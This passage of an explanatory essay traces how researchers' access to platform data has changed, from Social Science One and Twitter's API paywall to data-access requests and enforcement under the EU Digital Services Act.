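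The larger problem is that an ad archive would have left out the organic posts that made up most of the Russian campaign. Howard and colleagues had reported that the campaign was mostly organic only three months before the New York Times article.

It could still have given investigators a lead, because an ad shows which page paid for it. The German Marshall Fund's *Top Three Trends We Miss When Discussing Russian Ads* notes that content associated with the ads sometimes drew hundreds or thousands of reactions without paid promotion. A researcher who noticed a suspicious ad in 2016 could have examined the page's other posts, but only with access to them too.

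### Social Science One and the question of control

In 2018, meanwhile, Gary King of Harvard and Nathaniel Persily of Stanford set up Social Science One, a voluntary scheme that tested whether researchers could get Facebook's data without a law. They had begun talks with Facebook within days of the Cambridge Analytica scandal. In *A New Model for Industry–Academic Partnerships* (2019), King and Persily wrote that consultants and employees could see a company's data but needed its permission to publish, while independent academics could publish freely but could not see the data.

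Their solution was to give inside access and the freedom to publish to separate groups. A commission of senior academics would sign confidentiality agreements, see whatever it needed inside the company and give up the right to publish research based on what it saw. It would then choose data sets and invite other academics to propose studies. Those who won access could publish without Facebook's approval, and eight charitable foundations would pay for the work. If Facebook withheld something it had promised, the commission would have to report this publicly.

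Facebook still had a good deal of influence. Together with the foundations, it appointed the first co-chairs, and it had to agree to the general topic. Facebook said the project's focus would be "entirely prospective", on upcoming elections. The main data set began in January 2017, too late to answer the questions Howard and Gorwa had asked about the 2016 campaign.

Howard did not join Social Science One. He told Times Higher Education (2019) that its terms and conditions meant taking part "wasn't worth our time and effort". He could not see why it should review a project again if a funder such as the European Research Council had already reviewed the project's quality and ethics. This complaint about paperwork is understandable, but it leaves King's problem unsolved, because the research council could not make Facebook hand over data or check that the data were complete. Howard had also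 accepted a non-disclosure agreement to work on the Senate data.

Other academics objected more directly to Facebook's power. Charles Ess of the University of Oslo compared the arrangement to letting a fox guard the henhouse, since researchers often study the same policies that Facebook would apply to them. Andrew Chadwick of Loughborough University feared that the company would use the scheme to persuade politicians that it was dealing with its problems. Levi and Rajala (2020), in *Alternatives to Social Science One*, were more favorable, and thought the model reasonable for highly sensitive personal data but unnecessary for much else. They also argued that attempts to get a company's whole archive should not delay access to part of it.

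Delay soon became the scheme's main problem. In August 2019 the foundations threatened to withdraw unless Facebook delivered what it had promised. King told Times Higher Education that the company had unintentionally promised too much and then run into privacy and regulatory obstacles. About eighteen months into the project, Social Science One's *Public statement from the Co-Chairs and European Advisory Committee* said that Facebook had not provided "anything approaching adequate data access". The duty to report publicly had worked as intended, but the commission could not penalize Facebook.

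Facebook released a large data set in early 2020, about twenty months after the first call for proposals. It covered some 38 million web links, with random noise added to protect users. It left out links with fewer than about 100 public shares, which distorted the results. In an addendum to *Examining potential bias in large-scale censored data*, Allen, Mobius and colleagues (2022) estimate that fake news made up about 2.5% of clicks on Facebook in a representative sample, but 10% in the Social Science One data.

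In September 2021 Facebook announced that the data it gave researchers had left out users with no detectable political leaning, about half of its American users. With the corrected data, the fake news figure fell from 10% to 7%, so the mistake had made Facebook look worse than it was. A legal deadline might have produced the data sooner, but it would not have prevented this error. Howard's proposed audits might not have caught it either, because they were meant for algorithms, not the data companies give researchers.

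## The closing of platform interfaces and its effect on research

While the academics in Social Science One waited for their data, Facebook was closing the interfaces that other researchers used without a special agreement. After the Cambridge Analytica scandal in 2018, Facebook sharply restricted its Graph API, the main channel through which outside programs read its data. *Post-Post-API Age* (2025), a paper on how to study platforms when data is scarce, calls this a severe blow to the field. Facebook closed Instagram's API the same year. Times Higher Education reported that in September 2019 it also shut an API that gave researchers information about Facebook pages.

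The loss of page data mattered a good deal to the study of propaganda, because the Internet Research Agency had published so much through public pages. Richard Rogers of the University of Amsterdam, whose group builds data collection tools, told the magazine that researchers could no longer see which posts on Russian disinformation pages had attracted attention. He also could not study what kinds of posts animated alt-right groups, or how far human moderators were involved in removing content. The closures probably did not cause the gap in knowledge about moderators, because page data would not have shown what platforms removed and no major platform disclosed it.

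"Research access is bad – and getting worse," Howard said in the same article. He could not think of another time when the public had been so cut off from information about how society works, and pointed to the Second World War, when governments concealed economic and health data. The comparison is weak, since Facebook had never published most of its data. Some platforms were also more open. Reddit let researchers mine its site without restrictions, and Rogers called YouTube "very generous". But Howard was right that access was getting worse, and by the end of 2023 Reddit had restricted its free API too.

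### Twitter's paywall

Twitter gave academics more access before it ended their access. Its Academic API let them run complex searches of the archive back to the first tweets of 2006, so a team no longer had to choose its hashtags before an event began. *This Sample seems to be good enough!* (2022), a test of that API, warned that the archive lacked tweets Twitter had since removed. A researcher using it to study online abuse might instead measure how well Twitter removed abuse. The Streaming API did not have this gap, but it helped only teams that were already collecting tweets at the time.

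Elon Musk bought Twitter, now called X, in late 2022, and in February 2023 the company announced paid access tiers. The change interrupted some studies already under way. *Auditing the Compliance and Enforcement of Twitter's Advertising Policy* (2023) lost its free academic access during data collection, along with the field that named the application used to post each tweet. The study had used this field to identify ads. The field was also one of the few public clues to whether a person or a program had posted a tweet.

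That paper gives the price of the basic tier as $200 a month for 15,000 tweets. Before the change, anyone could collect up to two million recent tweets a month for free. *Social Media Bot Detection Research* (2025), a literature review, puts the price of a million tweets a month at $5,000. *RIP Twitter API* (Murtfeldt, Paik and colleagues, 2024) puts the top "Enterprise" tier at $42,000 a month.

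Oxford's French memo used 842,146 tweets, which would fit within one month of the $5,000 tier but take almost five years to collect on the basic tier. The Michigan memo drew on a national collection of about 22 million tweets, which would take 22 months to collect on the $5,000 tier and cost $110,000. A doctoral student therefore could not afford even a small election study, while a group with a large grant could still afford a small one but not easily a large one.

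Twitter also threatened to sue researchers who did not delete the Twitter data they already had, according to the same literature review. Researchers who deleted their data could no longer check their past findings. The Oxford project keeps an encrypted archive of its data sets so that it can revisit its results, according to its FAQs.

### CrowdTangle and the Oxford briefings

By 2020 the Oxford project had expanded well beyond Twitter and was publishing weekly briefings on misinformation that used data from Facebook, Instagram, Reddit, Telegram, Twitter and YouTube. The Facebook and Instagram data came through CrowdTangle, a monitoring tool that Facebook owned. A year earlier Howard had told Times Higher Education that there was "no access at all" to Instagram, which was either an overstatement or soon out of date.

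Au, Bright and Howard (2020) covered the days around the US presidential election in *Social Media Junk News around Absentee Vote Counts*. They tracked 142 junk news sites and 22 state-backed outlets, and compared the 15 most engaging of each with 15 major mainstream sources. Mainstream articles drew 74.2 million likes, shares, comments and other reactions, and junk articles drew 19.6 million. But junk articles averaged more reactions each, at 1,241 compared with 373 for mainstream articles. A study of Twitter alone could not have produced this comparison.

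The briefing also showed that even six interfaces revealed little about audiences. Its summary put the reach of mainstream articles at just under three billion users. Au and colleagues calculated this figure by adding up the followers of every account, page and group that shared an article, so someone who followed ten of them was counted ten times. They acknowledged that many followers might never have seen the articles, and that only the companies could check.

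Four of the six platforms have since closed or restricted the channels that the briefings used. Meta, Facebook's renamed parent company, shut CrowdTangle in 2024. Its replacement, the Meta Content Library, is open only to approved academic and non-profit researchers, which excludes most newsrooms. Twitter has also put its data behind a paywall and Reddit has restricted access, so nobody could now repeat the 2020 briefings by the same means.

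It is harder to say how much the closures changed the project's work. In July 2026 its FAQs still described Twitter's "free and public Streaming API" as the source for most of its analyses and did not mention the paywall. Its yearly inventory of government "cyber troops", however, relied heavily on news reports, which require no API. The project's main European grant had also ended in 2020, and its researchers had already turned to WhatsApp, AI-generated fakes and regulation, so the paywall would be only one possible cause of any drop in its Twitter studies after 2023.

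### How much research stopped

Evidence from the wider field is firmer. A survey covered in the Columbia Journalism Review's *Q&A* (2023) found that more than 100 projects had been cancelled, halted or moved to other platforms because of Twitter's paywall. The figure does not show what share of projects was affected, and it includes projects that continued on other platforms.

Murtfeldt and colleagues searched eight databases and found 33,306 studies based on Twitter data, published between 2006 and 2024, with 610,738 citations. In their October 2025 revision, they report that the number of studies grew by a median of 25% a year until 2023 and then fell by 13%. If the number had grown by another 25% instead, it would have been about 44% higher.

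The paywall may not explain all of that gap. According to a summary of *RIP Twitter API*, growth had already stopped in 2023, and the 13% fall came in 2024. Since studies usually take months or years to appear, most of those published in 2023 must have used data collected before the paywall. Something else was probably slowing the field as well, perhaps declining interest in Twitter.

But the 13% figure may understate the loss of new data. Murtfeldt and colleagues think much of the research published in 2024 used tweets collected before the closure, and they expect a further decline. They count a paper that reanalyses old tweets the same as one that follows a current election. *Social Media Bot Detection Research* likewise describes a field slowly shifting to other networks, with work on Twitter limited to old data sets.

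Less research on Twitter could have some benefit, because the platform was overrepresented in studies of social media. In a review cited by Times Higher Education in 2019, nearly two-thirds of papers used Twitter data and about one in ten used Facebook data, though Twitter was only the 12th most used social network. Studying more popular platforms would correct that imbalance, but researchers would need access to their data, and Meta was closing CrowdTangle at about the same time.

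### Two routes under EU law

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires the largest online services to give researchers access to data. Article 40 applies to platforms and search engines that at least 10% of the EU population, or about 45 million people, use each month, once the European Commission has designated them. The Commission added Reddit to the list in August 2026 (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*). Companies that break the rules risk a fine of up to 6% of worldwide annual turnover.

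Article 40(12) covers public data, such as posts that anyone can see. The platforms decide which researchers qualify. According to the Weizenbaum Institute, a German centre for research on digital society, researchers encountered inconsistent application forms, stalled requests and poor data in the rule's first year.

Article 40(4) covers data that is not public, such as the recommendations a platform has shown its users, as well as internal documents. A regulator, rather than the platform, decides who may have the data. The Oxford project could use Article 40(12) to obtain the posts needed for a junk news ratio, and Article 40(4) might give it the enforcement records and bot detection signals that Twitter had criticized outside research for lacking.

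Researchers apply for data under Article 40(4) through an online portal. They can send the application to the regulator in their own EU country, but its opinion is not binding. The regulator in the country where the platform has its EU base decides, and for most large platforms that is Ireland's Coimisiún na Meán. If that regulator approves the application, it sends the platform a formal request for the data.

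Applicants must belong to a research organisation, have no commercial interest in the work and be able to keep the data secure. They must explain why they need each kind of data and promise to publish their results free of charge. The research must concern "systemic risk" in the EU, a category that includes harm to elections and public debate. A study of several platforms needs a separate application for each, according to Bruns (2026), in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act*, a report on a conference talk by Katrin Weller of the German research institute GESIS.

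These conditions answer much of the privacy objection to Howard's 10% share. In the Cambridge Analytica case, they would have made the researcher's university answerable for how he stored and used the data, though they would not have guaranteed that he behaved well.

### The first applications

The portal opened on 28 October 2025. Coimisiún na Meán's *Researcher Survey on Article 40 Data Access* (2025) had found that 103 of 116 respondents planned to apply within a year. They expected to make 602 requests in all, according to *The DSA Two Year On and What's Next*, by the law firm Mason Hayes & Curran. If those requests had come in at an even pace, the regulators would have received about 335 by 19 May 2026. They had received 49, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). Weller said that by mid-September they had not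 approved any.

In *If at first you don't succeed* (2026), Catalina Goanta and Anda Iamnitchi describe their team's unsuccessful request for TikTok data. The team wanted to study how paid influencers and live streams had promoted candidates on the platform in Romania's 2024 presidential election. They applied on the day the portal opened, asking for public posts that TikTok's API did not deliver reliably and for non-public material such as reported content and internal moderation guidelines. On 19 February 2026, the Irish regulator rejected the application on five of seven criteria.

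Some of the reasons were administrative. The team failed to prove that its members were university researchers because it had sent documents in a language the Irish regulator could not accept. It had also applied before the regulator published its guidance for applicants. Other reasons were more substantive, including weak justification for the data and time periods it wanted. Goanta and Iamnitchi mostly blame themselves and advise others to involve university lawyers and security staff from the start. The two scholars had taken part in a pilot of the scheme and still misjudged what it required. Their case does not show that the law rules out a study of this kind.

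The procedure is also slow. The decision took 114 days, and an approval would only have started the platform's part of the process. The Oxford team published its French memo 34 days after it finished collecting tweets, in time for the vote. To do the same with Article 40(4) data, researchers would have to apply long before the campaign.

Researchers and platforms may also disagree about what counts as data. The DSA never defines the term, and *Regulating a floating signifier* (Annabell, 2026) argues that companies exploit this by treating data as anonymised, aggregated sets of numbers that the companies have defined in advance. Under that definition, a company could leave out internal documents or the individual records needed to study networks.

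### Enforcement against X, Meta and TikTok

In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million for breaching its transparency obligations, including the duty to give researchers access to public data. X then proposed an action plan, which the Commission accepted in July 2026. The Commission wrote in *Commission accepts X's action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (2026) that under the plan X will give eligible researchers free access to public data, screen their applications faster and stop forbidding them to scrape its site (collect public pages with their own software).

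This would reverse much of the 2023 paywall for researchers who qualify, but X has until January 2027 to carry it out. A board of national regulators judged the plan insufficient, mainly because of weaknesses in how X would audit the changes. Musk is trying to overturn the fine, and the US government says it will join the case on his side, according to Law360's *US Backs Elon Musk In €120M EU Digital Transparency Case*.

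The cases against Meta and TikTok have not gone as far. In October 2025 the European Commission announced in *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok and Meta in breach of their transparency obligations* (2025) that neither company appeared to give researchers adequate access to public data. This preliminary finding does not oblige either company to change anything. The Commission suspected that their procedures were burdensome and often left researchers with partial or unreliable data, according to SCL's *European Commission finds TikTok and Meta in breach of their transparency obligations* (2025).

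Both companies have since settled other parts of their cases. TikTok made binding commitments about advertising in December 2025, while the investigation into its data access continued. Meta's commitments, which the European Commission accepted on 30 November 2026, cover how users report illegal content and challenge moderation decisions. The Commission's *Commission accepts Meta's commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content* does not mention researchers' access.

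### Britain and the United States

An Oxford team could apply under Article 40, since British researchers do not need to be in the EU, but its research would have to concern risks there. A study of French voters could qualify, but one of only British or American voters would not.

Britain has the power to create its own scheme but has not used it. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 lets ministers require platforms to give researchers information about "online safety matters". The relevant section, *Information for research about online safety matters*, came fully into force on 20 August 2025, but it creates no right of access by itself. Ministers must consult on detailed regulations and then get Parliament's approval for them. It is also unclear how much lawful political propaganda would count as an online safety matter.

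In September 2026 a taskforce of academics and other experts recommended clearer legal guidance on scraping, common standards for data donation and, most ambitiously, an independent body that would approve researchers and give them secure access to platform data (Gardener, 2026, *Taskforce publishes final report on improving access to social media data*). Boutopoulou (2026), the taskforce report's lead author, writes in *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access* that the government still has to decide how such a body would be run and funded. Guidance on scraping could come much sooner, though it would help only with public data.

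The United States has no equivalent law. A bipartisan bill, the Platform Accountability and Transparency Act, was before the Senate again in September 2026, according to Boutopoulou. Congress considered an earlier version in 2021 but did not pass it.

### How the law compares with the project's requests

| What the project asked for | What EU law offers | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Account metadata and network data (2017) | Non-public data for vetted researchers | No approvals by mid-September 2026 |
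| An open and consistent API (2018) | Public data for eligible researchers | Platforms choose who qualifies, and their procedures differ |
| 10% of all user data for public uses (2018) | No equivalent | A general supply of data, including to journalists and civic groups |
| Regular audits of algorithms (2018) | Independent audits, and explanations of algorithms to regulators | Explanations to users as full as those Howard wanted |
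| A public archive of every ad (2019) | Public ad archives run by each platform | The independent council Howard proposed to run the archive |

The EU followed Howard's proposals most closely on advertising and audits, where platforms do not have to hand over people's private records. Its approach to non-public data is nearly the opposite of his 10% share, because Article 40(4) gives a specific team a specific set of data for a stated purpose.

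This approach protects users better, but it makes unexpected discoveries less likely. Article 40(4) requires researchers to decide in advance what data they need, as Bolsover and Howard had recommended. But they must often guess what a platform holds because, as Weller pointed out, the data catalogues platforms have published so far are superficial. The Oxford team could link the IRA's fake liberal and conservative accounts only because Twitter's files happened to include IP addresses. Under Article 40(4), a team would have to think to request those addresses, and justify the request, before seeing any sign of a link.
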